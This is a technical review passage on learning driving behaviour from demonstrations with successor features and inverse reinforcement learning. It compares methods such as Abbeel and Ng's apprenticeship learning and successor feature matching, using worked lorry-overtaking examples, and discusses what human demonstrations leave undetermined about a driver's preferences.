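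Pirotta and colleagues tested these methods on 21 tasks with four simulated bodies: a point in a maze, a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot. Each method received one demonstration. The score is the imitator's return as a share of the demonstrator's:

| Method | Score | Time per new demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Average of B | 68.8% | Under 5 seconds |
| Search for z by cloning | 68.2% | 1 minute |
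| Ordinary behavioural cloning | 30.9% | 3 h 14 min |
| TD3-IL, reinforcement learning with a reward for the demonstrator's states | 70.0% | 7 h 3 min |

Averaging B came within about a point of the best conventional method and took a few seconds instead of seven hours, not counting the pre-training that each environment requires once. Heading for the demonstrator's later states scored highest, at 76.6%, but it only retraces one recording and produces no policy for use elsewhere. Pirotta and colleagues also warn that an imperfect model may never reach the demonstrator's level, even with unlimited demonstrations, because the right policy may not be among those it has learned.

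### What a task vector misses about a driver

An average of visited states loses even the little information about order that a discounted total keeps. When order matters, Pirotta and colleagues suggest training B on pairs of consecutive states. For driving, these pairs would also show a lane change as a move from one lane to another.

It is harder to correct for what the driver could not do. Time behind a lorry is evidence of a preference only if the driver could easily have been elsewhere. Suppose the overtaking lane is full for most of the recording, and a driver who wants to overtake spends seven steps out of ten behind the lorry. Then z = (0.7, 0.3), staying is worth 14 and overtaking 6, and the car stays behind lorries even when the lane is free. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) prove more generally that inference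 with forward-backward models systematically misidentifies the demonstrator's policy because it leaves out the partition function, a normalising term that reflects how much reward other possible trajectories would have earned.

Their own method assumes that the demonstrator is trying to reach a single goal state and infers that state from one recording. It outperformed earlier zero-shot imitation methods, including on tasks with no particular goal state. A goal state would suit parking or taking an exit, but a preference for long gaps throughout a journey is harder to summarise as a single state.

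*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* reports that these models also fail to react when the environment's dynamics change, which for a car would include other drivers becoming less willing to make room. In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026) leave the pre-trained model unchanged and choose z more cautiously. They look for the z that minimises imitation error after an adversary has shifted the demonstrator's time towards the situations that the policy imitates worst.

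Suppose one candidate z has an error of 1 in every scene, while another has an error of 0.5 in nine scenes out of ten and 4 in the tenth, which involves merging. Ordinary inference selects the second because its average error is 0.85. If the adversary can turn another 20% of the scenes into merging scenes, that average rises to 0.85 + 0.2 × (4 − 0.5) = 1.55, so the robust method selects the first. In three simulated environments, policies chosen this way performed substantially better under changed dynamics and remained competitive under the original ones.

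The theory is less useful over long horizons. If the probabilities of the next state can shift by up to ε′, the demonstrator's distribution of time across states can shift by up to γε′/(1 − γ). With ε′ = 0.01, this is 0.09 for γ = 0.9 but 0.99 for γ = 0.99, where the maximum is 1. At ten steps per second, γ = 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about ten seconds, which would mean preparing for almost any traffic unless someone sets a tighter limit by judgement.

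Researchers are also still changing the pre-training method. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) finds problems in how forward-backward training optimises its networks, and its simpler version achieved 24% higher returns. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) steered training towards recorded human movement, and their simulated humanoid moved more like a person while remaining competitive with methods built for single tasks. Recorded traffic could guide training for a car in the same way, since most randomly drawn rewards would produce driving unlike any seen on real roads.

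### How close this comes to driving

There seems to be no published test of a forward-backward model on driving. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) described the original approach as proven only on toy problems and fairly simple locomotion, with training data from undirected exploration. The paper's improved version also learned from other kinds of data, which matters for driving because a car cannot explore public roads at random.

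The nearest driving experiment, *InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), uses a different method. It pre-trained a car in CARLA with a world model, which is a learned simulator of what happens next. The car received no task reward, only an internal reward for reaching situations where several predictors disagreed, which led it to explore. It practised for 500,000 steps, or about 14 hours of driving, in one simulated town. In a second town, the frozen exploration policy was more robust than policies trained with two other kinds of internal reward. This supports practice without a task reward as a way to learn about roads, but the method has no preference vector and infers nothing from demonstrations.

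Khanzada and Kwon returned to hand-weighted rewards for another 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, to teach the car to follow lanes and avoid collisions. The lane-following reward gives 100 for reaching the destination and deducts 30 for a collision. If each counts once per drive and we ignore the smaller terms and discounting, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as the car arrives more than 23% of the time. The collision-avoidance reward deducts 80 for a collision, which raises the break-even point to 44%. Both rewards would fail the risk check that Knox and colleagues applied to published rewards.

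## Matching a driver's successor features directly

The methods so far infer a preference vector or a task vector, and then find a policy that suits it. A learner can also imitate a driver without inferring either vector. If the learner's expected discounted sums of cumulants equal the driver's, both earn the same return under every reward that is a weighted sum of those cumulants, including the driver's unknown reward.

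Let Ψ_E be the driver's successor features averaged over the situations in which drives begin, and Ψ_π the same average for the learner's policy. For any preference vector w,

|Ψ_Eᵀw − Ψ_πᵀw| = |(Ψ_E − Ψ_π)ᵀw| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖Ψ_E − Ψ_π‖

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths. Suppose the hurried driver behind the lorry has Ψ_E = (9.6, 1, 0.3) and the learner has reached (9.4, 1, 0.35). The difference between these vectors has length about 0.21 and the hurried driver's weight vector has length 2.45, so the two returns differ by at most about 0.5. The actual difference is 0.3. The guarantee covers totals over whole drives, so two drivers with equal totals can still behave differently along the way.

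### Five driving styles from two minutes each

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this argument to copy driving styles. Their algorithm does compute weights, but only as a tool for finding a policy that matches:

1. Start with any policy and run it to measure Ψ_π.
2. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, under which the driver beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
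3. Stop if that margin is below a tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, measure its Ψ_π and return to step 2.

This produces a collection of policies. A person can test them and pick one, or the learner can choose one at random at the start of each drive, with probabilities that bring the average successor features as close as possible to Ψ_E. In a simpler version, step 2 sets w to the difference between Ψ_E and a running average of the successor features of the policies found so far.

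Abbeel and Ng also prove how many recorded drives are enough:

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of cumulants and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 15 cumulants, a 5% chance of failure and a tolerance of 10% of the largest possible return, the formula gives about 19,000 drives. This is for the worst case, and a single drive per style was enough in the paper's driving experiment.

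The simulated car travelled along a three-lane motorway at a fixed 25 m/s, faster than all other traffic. It could steer into any of the lanes or leave the road on either side, and sometimes only leaving the road would prevent a crash. Abbeel and Ng defined 15 cumulants, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the two researchers then drove the car for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and they chose a policy by inspection.

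The table gives some of the published results, with the demonstrator's figure first in each pair and the learned policy's second. The demonstrator's figures for the five positions add up to 1, so they can be read as shares of the drive.

| Style | Collisions | Middle lane | Right lane | Learned weights (collision, middle, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0 / 0.0001 | 0.20 / 0.23 | 0.60 / 0.60 | −0.077, 0.008, 0.032 |
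| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.47 / 0.32 | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.234, 0.049, 0.058 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0 / 0 | 0.003 / 0 | 0.71 / 0.74 | −0.106, −0.039, 0.093 |
| Right lane nasty: drive off-road, return to hit cars | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.003 / 0 | 0.29 / 0.27 | 0.108, −0.067, 0.059 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.06 / 0.05 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0.009, 0.813, −0.510 |

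Abbeel and Ng judged that the algorithm mimicked every style, but they could not score it because there was no true reward. The poorest match was for the nasty style, in which the demonstrator split the time evenly between the middle and right lanes while the learned policy favoured the right. The table may contain an error, because the demonstrator's figures for the two right-lane styles are the same two numbers swapped (0.7058 in the lane and 0.2908 off-road on the right, then the reverse). Two separate drives are unlikely to match to four decimal places.

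The signs of the weights mostly make sense. Collisions have a negative weight in both nice styles and a positive one in both nasty styles. The relative sizes of the weights are less reliable. The nice demonstrator preferred the middle lane to the left, but the learned weights for the two lanes are almost equal (0.0078 and 0.0077). Abbeel and Ng state that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. Each set of weights separates the driver from the policies found so far, so a weight near zero can mean that the earlier policies already matched that cumulant, even if the driver cares about it.

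### Working from a fixed set of recordings

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has to run every new policy to measure its totals, which requires a simulator or a road. Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, estimated the totals from a fixed set of recordings instead. They trained a neural network by temporal difference learning, with the target

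Φ(s,a) + γE[Ψ(s′,a′)], where the policy under test chooses a′

The state, action and next state come from the recording, and only the next action comes from the new policy. The network can therefore estimate the effects of a policy without anyone running it.

This works only for policies close to the recorded behaviour. If every recorded driver overtook the lorry, the data don't show what happens when a driver stays behind it, so the estimate for a policy that stays behind is a guess. Lee and colleagues therefore start from a policy close to the demonstrator's. They train a network to predict the demonstrator's action and the next state, then use its action predictions as the first policy and its hidden layers as the cumulants. They then find the weights with Abbeel and Ng's margin method.

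None of the tests involved road driving. On three standard control problems, the method came close to matching the demonstrator with about a tenth of the data that two earlier batch methods needed. The larger test used the records of 17,898 intensive-care patients with sepsis to predict which of five dose levels of a blood-pressure drug the clinicians chose. The method matched 79% of their choices, compared with 39% and 36% for the earlier methods.

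The starting policy alone matched 80%, so matching successor features did not improve the predictions. The two earlier methods began from the same policy and ended far below 80%, which shows how easily errors in the estimated totals can make a good policy much worse. Lee and colleagues did gain a reward function, with almost no loss of accuracy. It penalised withholding the drug from patients with low blood pressure, for example, and clinical experts found such patterns sensible.

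### Turning the gap into a policy update

In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) train a policy in a simulator, repeatedly adjusting it to shrink the gap Ψ_E − Ψ_π. They do not keep a lasting set of weights.

Ψ_E is the discounted sum of cumulants along the recorded drive. The learner's own Ψ comes from temporal difference learning on a store of its past experience, with the current policy choosing the next action. The method also needs Ψ_π, the average for the start of a drive. Measuring that directly would mean waiting for whole drives to finish, and the results would vary widely. Jain and colleagues prove that ordinary steps from the middle of drives are enough:

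Ψ_π = E[Ψ(s,a) − γΨ(s′,a′)]/(1 − γ)

If a policy overtakes the lorry at once and γ = 0.9, discounting gives the first step a weight of 0.1 and the later steps, in the free lane, a total weight of 0.9. The bracket is (9.6, 1, 0.3) − 0.9 × (10, 0, 0) = (0.6, 1, 0.3) for the first step and (1, 0, 0) afterwards. The weighted average is (0.96, 0.1, 0.03), and dividing it by 1 − γ = 0.1 recovers the successor features at the first step, (9.6, 1, 0.3).

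The proof depends on that weighting. If a program sampled all the steps of a 1,000-step drive equally often, the result would be about (10, 0.01, 0.003), and the lane change would add almost nothing to the learner's total while still counting in the driver's.

Once both totals are known, the gap itself becomes a set of weights, which Jain and colleagues call the witness:

ŵ = Ψ_E − Ψ_π

Many imitation methods, including GAIL, find the reward that best separates the demonstrator from the learner by training a second network as the learner's adversary, and this training is often unstable. If the reward must be a weighted sum of features, with a weight vector of limited length, the best weights can be computed directly. They point along the gap between the demonstrator's and the learner's successor features, because a dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way. Abbeel and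 Ng's simpler algorithm also used the gap as its weights, but it solved a complete reinforcement learning problem each time. Jain and colleagues instead update the learner by one small step before recomputing the gap.

The step follows the policy gradient

ŵᵀE[∇log π(a|s) Ψ(s,a)]

where ∇log π(a|s) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes action a more likely. Actions whose consequences would close the gap become more frequent. No separate value network is needed, because Ψᵀŵ is already the action value for the witness reward. For continuous controls such as steering, a second version of the formula uses the change in Ψ that a slight change in the action would cause.

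Suppose the learner overtakes the lorry with probability p and the demonstrator is the hurried driver, who always overtakes. The gap is (1 − p) × (3.6, 1, −0.7). Raising p moves the learner's totals in the direction (3.6, 1, −0.7), so the slope is 14.45 × (1 − p), which stays positive until the learner always overtakes.

The witness does not reliably show what the driver wants. While the learner stays behind the lorry, the witness's weight on lane changes is +1, although the hurried driver dislikes them. If the learner later changes lanes more often than the driver, the weight turns negative. As the gap between their successor features shrinks towards zero, its direction increasingly reflects estimation error.

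If the cumulants depend only on the state, computing Ψ_E requires only a list of the states the demonstrator visited, not the actions taken. The learner finds out from its own practice which actions lead to those states. However, *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation without actions, cautions that matching the states visited does not in general ensure similar behaviour. In driving, the state would have to include the indicator lights and the previous lane. Otherwise, the learner could match a driver's lane positions without ever signalling.

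### Results on ten movement tasks

Jain and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks with three simulated bodies (a cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot), and none of the tasks involved driving. Each learner received one demonstration from a trained program and practised for a million steps. Averaging the published returns over the ten tasks gives:

| Method | Uses the demonstrator's actions | Trains an adversary | Main test | Weaker learning algorithm |
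|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor Feature Matching | No | No | 810 | 793 |
| GAIfO | No | Yes | 676 | 562 |
| Moment matching | No | Yes | 624 | 420 |
| OPOLO | No | Yes | 613 | Not tested |
| Behavioural cloning | Yes | No | 139 | Not tested |
| IQ-Learn | Yes | No | 122 | Not tested |

Successor Feature Matching had the highest return on six of the ten tasks. Its performance fell only slightly when Jain and colleagues replaced the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm, TD7, with the older TD3, whereas the performance of the two adversarial methods in that comparison fell much more. Jain and colleagues implemented those two methods themselves, though they added several standard techniques to stabilise them. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) presents a later adversarial method that also learns from a single demonstration without actions.

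For a car that acts ten times per second, a million steps is about 28 hours of practice. Much of the driving would be bad, so the car would have to practise in a simulator with realistic traffic. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not solve the problem of exploration, since a learner has to come across the demonstrator's behaviour by chance before it can reinforce that behaviour.

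### Rewarding what the demonstrator did often

In *SR-Reward*, Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025) also start from the demonstrator's successor features but turn them into a reward. They learn Ψ from the recordings by temporal difference learning, on cumulants that combine learned state features with the action. The reward for a state and action is the length of the vector, ‖Ψ(s,a)‖. This length is meant to reflect how often the demonstrator visits a state and takes an action there, so maximising it should lead the learner along the demonstrator's usual path.

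The method works entirely from stored recordings, with no practice, but it needs the demonstrator's actions. Because a network can assign high rewards to situations it has never seen, Azad and colleagues add random noise to recorded states and actions and train the reward to fall as these noisy copies get farther from the originals. This reduces the problem only near the demonstrations. They recommend the method for learning from stored data.

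They tested SR-Reward on 11 simulated tasks, again without driving. On the eight that came with a true reward, learners trained on SR-Reward did about as well as those trained on the true reward, and sometimes better. One of the two learning algorithms scored 117 at hammering a nail with SR-Reward and 71 with the true reward. SR-Reward also did about as well as behavioural cloning on those eight tasks. It did better than behavioural cloning on two harder tasks, scoring 71 against 51 for stacking cubes and 52 against 20 for turning a tap.

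It is less clear why the length should work as a reward. Azad and colleagues scale the state features so that they add up to 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, an exact Ψ for those features then adds up to 10 in every situation, however often the demonstrator visited it. Its length still depends on how the total is divided. A future spent on one feature, (10, 0), has a length of 10, while one split evenly between two, (5, 5), has a length of about 7.1. The length of an exact Ψ would therefore reward concentration on a few features more than how often the demonstrator visited a situation. Azad and colleagues leave the theory to future work, and the noise-based correction may account for part of the method's success.

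The length is also the same whether a driver likes or dislikes a cumulant. With the hand-written cumulants in the lorry example, overtaking into a full lane has Ψ = (6.9, 1, 2.1) and a length of 7.3, compared with 6.1 for staying. Part of that higher score comes from driving close to other cars.

### Missing cumulants and copied mistakes

The guarantee for matching holds only for rewards built from the chosen cumulants. If the list contains progress and lane changes but not closeness, a learner can match the hurried driver's successor features exactly while cutting in on other cars. With γ = 0.9, total discounted closeness can be anything from 0 to 10, so with a weight of −2 on closeness, the returns could differ by up to 20 despite the exact match.

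Learned cumulants carry a similar risk. Jain and colleagues tried six ways of obtaining them, including a network with random weights and one trained to predict the next state. Predicting the next state worked best overall, but results varied by task. On the four-legged walking task, the return ranged from 129 for cumulants trained to predict the action between two states to 849 for cumulants trained adversarially. On one of the two-legged tasks, the action-predicting cumulants did best. Without a true reward to score against, a team would have trouble telling in advance which cumulants to trust. For harder tasks, Jain and colleagues suggest pre-trained cumulants, as in the previous section.

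Even with the right cumulants, matching reproduces the demonstrator's faults. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a comparison of driving systems, lists this as a general limit of imitation, along with the inability to find strategies that the demonstrator never showed. Matching can also make a better driver worse. Suppose the demonstrator cuts in sharply and has Ψ_E = (9.6, 1, 0.8), while the learner overtakes more smoothly and has (9.6, 1, 0.3). The gap is (0, 0, 0.5), so the witness rewards the learner for getting closer to other cars. Abbeel and Ng copied bad driving deliberately in their nasty style, and the learned policy collided slightly more often than its demonstrator.

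One remedy is to cap the imitation error instead of minimising it, and to optimise performance within that cap. *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (2026) applies this to racing, where the aim is to be fast while driving like a professional. Someone must then write the performance objective, which brings back an explicit reward.

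### Half hurried, half calm

When the recordings come from many people, their average successor features may also describe none of them. Suppose half of the drivers behind the lorry are hurried and overtake, with Ψ = (9.6, 1, 0.3), while the other half are calm and stay behind it, with Ψ = (6, 0, 1). The average is then (7.8, 0.5, 0.65).

A learner that matches this average overtakes half the time, because the slope of its objective, 14.45 × (0.5 − p), is zero at p = 0.5. This could be a fair model of traffic as a whole, but it is not the best choice for either kind of passenger. The mixture is worth 6 under the hurried driver's weights, compared with 8 for overtaking, and 3.5 under the calm driver's weights, compared with 4 for staying.

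A driver who doesn't act randomly can also come close to the same average. If a driver always follows the lorry for t steps and then overtakes, the totals lie a fraction 0.9ᵗ of the way from staying to overtaking. This fraction is one half when t is about 6.6. So a car that always overtakes after six or seven steps has almost the same successor features as the mixed group, although nobody in the recordings drives that way.

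If the recordings lack driver labels, or show each driver too briefly to match separately, an algorithm can first sort the recordings by driving style. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) does this for the surrounding vehicles in a driving simulator. A pre-trained network assigns each vehicle's recent motion to one of three style clusters, and each cluster has its own expert networks, trained to reproduce recorded movements. With only three clusters, each still contains a mixture of driving styles.

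### Driving without an adjustable preference

With hand-written cumulants, a matched policy's Ψ gives the expected number of lane changes, but not what the driver would give up to avoid one. A passenger who wants fewer lane changes has no weight to lower. The engineer could lower the target for lane changes, but would have to guess how much progress to give up in exchange and then retrain the policy.

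The loss is more serious when traffic changes. Suppose the hurried driver was recorded with a free overtaking lane, so the target is (9.6, 1, 0.3), but the learner finds that lane full. Staying now gives (6, 0, 1) and overtaking gives (6.9, 1, 2.1). Neither matches the target, but overtaking is closer, at a distance of 3.2 compared with 3.8, so the learner overtakes. The hurried driver would stay, because staying is worth 4 under that driver's weights and overtaking only 1.7. A learner using those weights would also stay, but this one is matching what the driver achieved in the old traffic.

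One reason to give up an explicit reward was to avoid the slow alternation between learning a reward and learning a policy for it, but newer work suggests that a reward may be recoverable without that alternation. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovers a reward from recordings in three stages, each run once. The method first trains a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into actions like the demonstrator's, and uses it to learn how an action's value changes as the action changes. It then corrects the values by an offset for each state, and finally subtracts the discounted value of the next state to obtain the reward, much as ITD does. On simulated mazes, robot manipulation and block pushing, it matched or beat existing methods at recovering the reward and in most settings trained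 two to three times faster. It has no preference vector either, but an engineer could examine the reward or train a policy on it in different traffic.

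## What demonstrations from human drivers leave undetermined

Most successor-feature studies that learn driving from demonstrations have used simulated drivers. Filos and colleagues observed cars that followed scripted, near-optimal policies. *Basis for Intentions* scored its results against the demonstrator's true reward, which is unknown for a real person. In Abbeel and Ng's experiment, a person drove, but in a simulator. Lee and colleagues also learned successor features from human decisions, but those of intensive-care clinicians. No published study seems to have learned successor features from recorded human traffic.

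A scripted driver meets the methods' assumptions by design. Its preferences never change, every recording is labelled, and it reacts only to things that the simulator records. Human drivers may violate all of these assumptions. More data would reduce some of the resulting problems, but others would remain even with unlimited data.

### Different preferences, same driving

Skalse and colleagues showed that many reward functions fit even unlimited demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call these rewards the feasible set in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. The set is unbounded whether the driver always takes the best action, follows a Boltzmann policy, or also values randomness for its own sake.

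Potential-based shaping accounts for much of this freedom. A fixed list of cumulants reduces it, but the weighted sums that still fit the demonstrations can describe very different drivers. The calm driver behind the lorry has weights of (1, −6, −2) on progress, lane changes and closeness. With γ = 0.9, this driver overtakes 27% of the time when the other lane is free. Weights of (0.3, 0.16, 3.2) also give 27%, but they describe a driver who enjoys being close to other cars and doesn't mind changing lanes.

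An observer can tell the two drivers apart when the overtaking lane is full. The calm driver would pull out into it about once in 1,500 encounters, and the driver who enjoys closeness would do so 98% of the time. Varied traffic is therefore more informative than a longer recording of the same traffic.

The discount factor is harder to pin down. If the observer puts no limits on the reward, a single kind of traffic contains no information about γ at all. For any γ, including 0, the reward

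r̂(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γE[log π(a′|s′)]

has log π(a|s) as its action values, and a Boltzmann driver with those values behaves exactly as the recorded driver did. With γ = 0, the same behaviour belongs to somebody with no interest in the future.

A fixed list of cumulants helps here too, but only if the recordings contain enough different choices. With γ = 0.5, a driver with weights of about (19.7, −8.7, −2) overtakes as often as the calm driver, both when the other lane is free and when it is full. From these choices alone, an observer can't tell whether the driver is patient and dislikes changing lanes, or looks about two steps ahead and cares a great deal about speed. With three weights to fit, the observer needs recordings of at least four different kinds of choice to be able to rule out a wrong value of γ.

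Demonstrations also leave the overall scale of the weights unknown, because it depends on the temperature, but they do reveal the ratios between weights. With hand-written cumulants, an observer can therefore work out that the calm driver would give up as much as six steps of full-speed progress to avoid one lane change, but not which of two drivers would mind a lane change more.

### What a second kind of traffic adds

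The same driver in different traffic can remove most of the shaping ambiguity. In one kind of traffic, and with the temperature fixed, every reward that fits equals the true one plus F(s) − γE[F(s′)]. If the same reward also has to fit in other traffic, where it may need a different function G, then for every state and action

F(s) − γE₁[F(s′)] = G(s) − γE₂[G(s′)]

E₁ and E₂ are the averages over next states in the two kinds of traffic.

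In the lorry example, pulling out always leads to the free lane. Suppose that on a busier road it does so only half the time, and otherwise leaves the car behind another lorry. Staying in lane and driving on in the free lane work the same way on both roads, so with γ = 0.9 their equations give 0.1F = 0.1G in both states, and F and G are equal. The equation for pulling out then becomes

F(lorry) − 0.9F(free) = F(lorry) − 0.9 × [½F(free) + ½F(lorry)]

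This holds only if F(free) = F(lorry). F is then constant and adds the same amount to every reward. A shaped reward that gives the calm driver credit for changing lanes no longer fits.

Observing the driver under two known discount factors has the same effect. If the driver acts with γ = 0.5 on the second occasion, the equations for staying and for driving on imply that G is one fifth of F, and the equation for pulling out again implies that F is constant.

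Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for drivers who follow the maximum-entropy model, demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant.

The environments have to differ in how traffic responds to the driver's actions, because a second motorway with the same chances of a free lane only repeats the equations of the first. The observer also has to know these responses on both roads. The driver must have the same reward and temperature on both, which is not true of someone who is relaxed on an empty motorway and tense in city traffic. Nobody can set a person's γ to obtain demonstrations under a second discount factor. An exit just ahead may partly substitute for this, because it cuts short the benefit of overtaking, but the observer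 then has to know that the driver means to take the exit.

### Using the average of the rewards that fit

When no second environment is available, a car still has to act on some reward. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing approaches into three groups. The first picks any reward that fits the demonstrations, which often generalises badly. The second prepares for the worst of the rewards that fit, which can be too cautious and is hard to compute. The third minimises the average loss over all the rewards that fit.

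They prefer to minimise the average loss. The loss under a reward r is the best achievable value under r minus the value of the chosen policy. The best achievable value doesn't depend on which policy is chosen, and a policy's value is linear in r, so minimising the average loss is the same as planning with the average reward, which they call the centroid.

The calm driver's rewards illustrate this. Suppose nine out of ten attempts to pull out now leave the car behind another lorry. The middle columns give the one-step rewards.

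| Reward | Stay | Pull out | Drive on in free lane | Choice in the new traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.4 | −6 | 1 | Stay |
| Candidate A | 0.5 | −3.2 | 0.8 | Stay |
| Candidate B | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | Pull out |
| Average of A and B | 0.5 | −0.95 | 0.55 | Stay |

Both candidates fit the calm driver's behaviour perfectly in the old traffic. In the new traffic, a car that planned with B would keep pulling out, because B adds 1.3 for each attempt. Under the average, staying is worth 5 and pulling out about 3.6, so the car would stay, as the calm driver would.

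The result depends on which candidates go into the average. A third candidate, with rewards of 0.5, 5.8 and −0.2, fits the old traffic just as well. The average of all three equals B, so using it makes the car pull out again.

The feasible set is unbounded, so it has to be restricted before taking an average. The usual way is to keep only the rewards whose entries lie between −1 and 1 and weight them equally. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies before the observer has seen any behaviour. They reshape the set so that every policy starts out equally likely, derive a formula for its centroid, and give an efficient algorithm for estimating it from a fixed set of recordings.

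That is a sensible default for an observer who knows nothing about the demonstrator. But an engineer who models drivers knows, for example, that hardly anyone wants to hit a barrier, and a uniform prior over policies leaves out such knowledge. The centroid is a way to choose under ambiguity, and it doesn't identify the driver's actual reward.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

The results above all take the model of the driver as given. If an observer also has to work out how well the driver acts on their preferences, behaviour alone settles much less. Let β measure how reliably a driver picks the better option:

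π(a|s) ∝ exp(β Ψ(s,a)ᵀw)

Only the product of β and w affects the choices, so reversing the sign of both changes nothing. At least three accounts fit the calm driver's 27%:

- The driver has weights of (1, −6, −2) and usually picks the better option (β = 1).
- The driver has weights of (−1, 6, 2), loves changing lanes, and usually picks the worse option (β = −1).
- The driver has no preferences and overtakes 27% of the time out of habit.

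Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour a "planner". Any behaviour fits many combinations of planner and reward, and a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the absurd ones. A full account of a person's preferences and errors determines how they behave, so it must contain at least as much information as a description of the behaviour. The habit account is little more than that description, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be.

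In practice, the difficulty comes from ordinary errors rather than far-fetched preferences, such as a calm driver's secret love of changing lanes. Suppose a driver has a weight of −2 on closeness but perceives only half the true closeness. An observer with accurate measurements would infer a weight of −1. With that weight, a car with accurate sensors would copy the driver's gaps, including the mistake, while with a weight of −2 it would leave longer gaps than the driver did. The recordings are the same whether the driver misperceives closeness and might welcome the longer gaps, or judges distances correctly and would find the car timid.

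One reply is to add assumptions, as every method in this field already does. The usual one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can work, but argue that they have to come from outside the observed behaviour, so more driving data cannot confirm them.

An engineer could also measure the errors separately, for example by testing how well a driver judges distances. If the driver perceives half the true closeness, the engineer would double the inferred weight. This assumes that the driver tries to answer the test correctly and makes the same error on the road.

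Some methods also ask people to compare pairs of drives, but someone must still choose the features. Katz, Maleki and colleagues warn in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* that a hand-coded list can fail to represent what users want. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a driver takes over from the car and explains why. A language model then estimates how far to move the weight of each feature, on a scale from 0 to 6, and attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each estimate. If a driver brakes beside roadworks, the correction alone could mean "slower" or "further from the cones", and a short explanation can show which the driver meant.

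Comparisons and explanations are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to them. They help if people make different mistakes when comparing drives than when driving, so that each kind of evidence can expose errors in the other. This is a further assumption, though a plausible one, since a passenger choosing between two recordings is under no time pressure.

A car can predict the drivers around it in familiar traffic without separating their preferences from their mistakes. It needs that separation when it is supposed to do what its passenger wants, and do it better than the passenger could.

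### One label and one set of preferences per driver

Successor-feature methods for several drivers add further assumptions. Filos and colleagues, for example, label every demonstration with its driver's identifier. In recorded traffic, an identifier lasts only while the vehicle is in view, so a commuter who passes on three mornings appears as three unrelated vehicles. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) describes highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways that contains about 110,000 vehicle trajectories. Each recording covers about 420 m of road, which a car at 100 km/h crosses in about 15 seconds.

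The usual way to get enough data is to pool similar drivers. *HAD-Gen* (2025) groups trajectories into driving styles by risk, measured by the time gap to the car ahead and the inverse of the time to collision, and then fits one set of reward weights to each style. However, these groupings can reflect a driver's situation rather than their preferences. If another car cuts in front of a calm driver, the time gap shrinks without the driver choosing it, and the method may then classify them as risky from a 15-second recording.

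Even when every recording is labelled with the right driver, that driver's mood can vary between recordings, but Filos and colleagues keep w constant over time and across all of a driver's recordings. Suppose someone drives with the hurried weights, (1, −1, −2), when late for work and with the calm weights at weekends, and half of the recordings come from each. With a free lane, this person overtakes 98% of the time on workdays and 27% at weekends, or about 63% overall. If the other two weights are known, fitting a single preference vector to this average gives a weight of about −4.5 on lane changes, which is wrong for both workdays and weekends. The fitted weights also predict badly in other scenes. For example, the person pulls out into a full lane once in 22 encounters on average, but the fitted weights predict once in about 330.

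The observer can tell from such a mismatch that one vector is not enough. The observer can then either fit a separate w to each trip, which leaves much less data for each fit, or record the circumstances and let w depend on them.

*PersonaDrive* (2026) collected data that suit the second approach. Each of its 15 participants drove the same routes three times in a simulator connected to CARLA, following a different instruction each time. Under the conservative instruction, for example, they were to keep a low target speed and yield whenever possible. The order was random so that familiarity with a route would not be mistaken for a change of style. The recordings total about two hours, or less than three minutes per person for each style. They show the same person driving in several styles on the same road, but someone acting out an instruction may exaggerate compared with a driver who is really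 late.

### Causes that the recording leaves out

The methods also assume that the recorded state contains everything the driver reacted to. Suppose the hurried driver takes the next exit on half of their trips and always stays behind the lorry on those trips, but overtakes it on 98% of the others. If the recording doesn't show where the driver is going, the observer sees them overtake on 49% of all trips and infers a weight of about −5 on lane changes instead of −1, which makes the hurried driver look almost like the calm one.

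The remedy here is to add the missing cause to the state. Konstantinidis and colleagues give every vehicle in their simulation a route and exclude recorded situations in which they could not assign one. On the road, a car would first have to estimate the likely routes of nearby vehicles.

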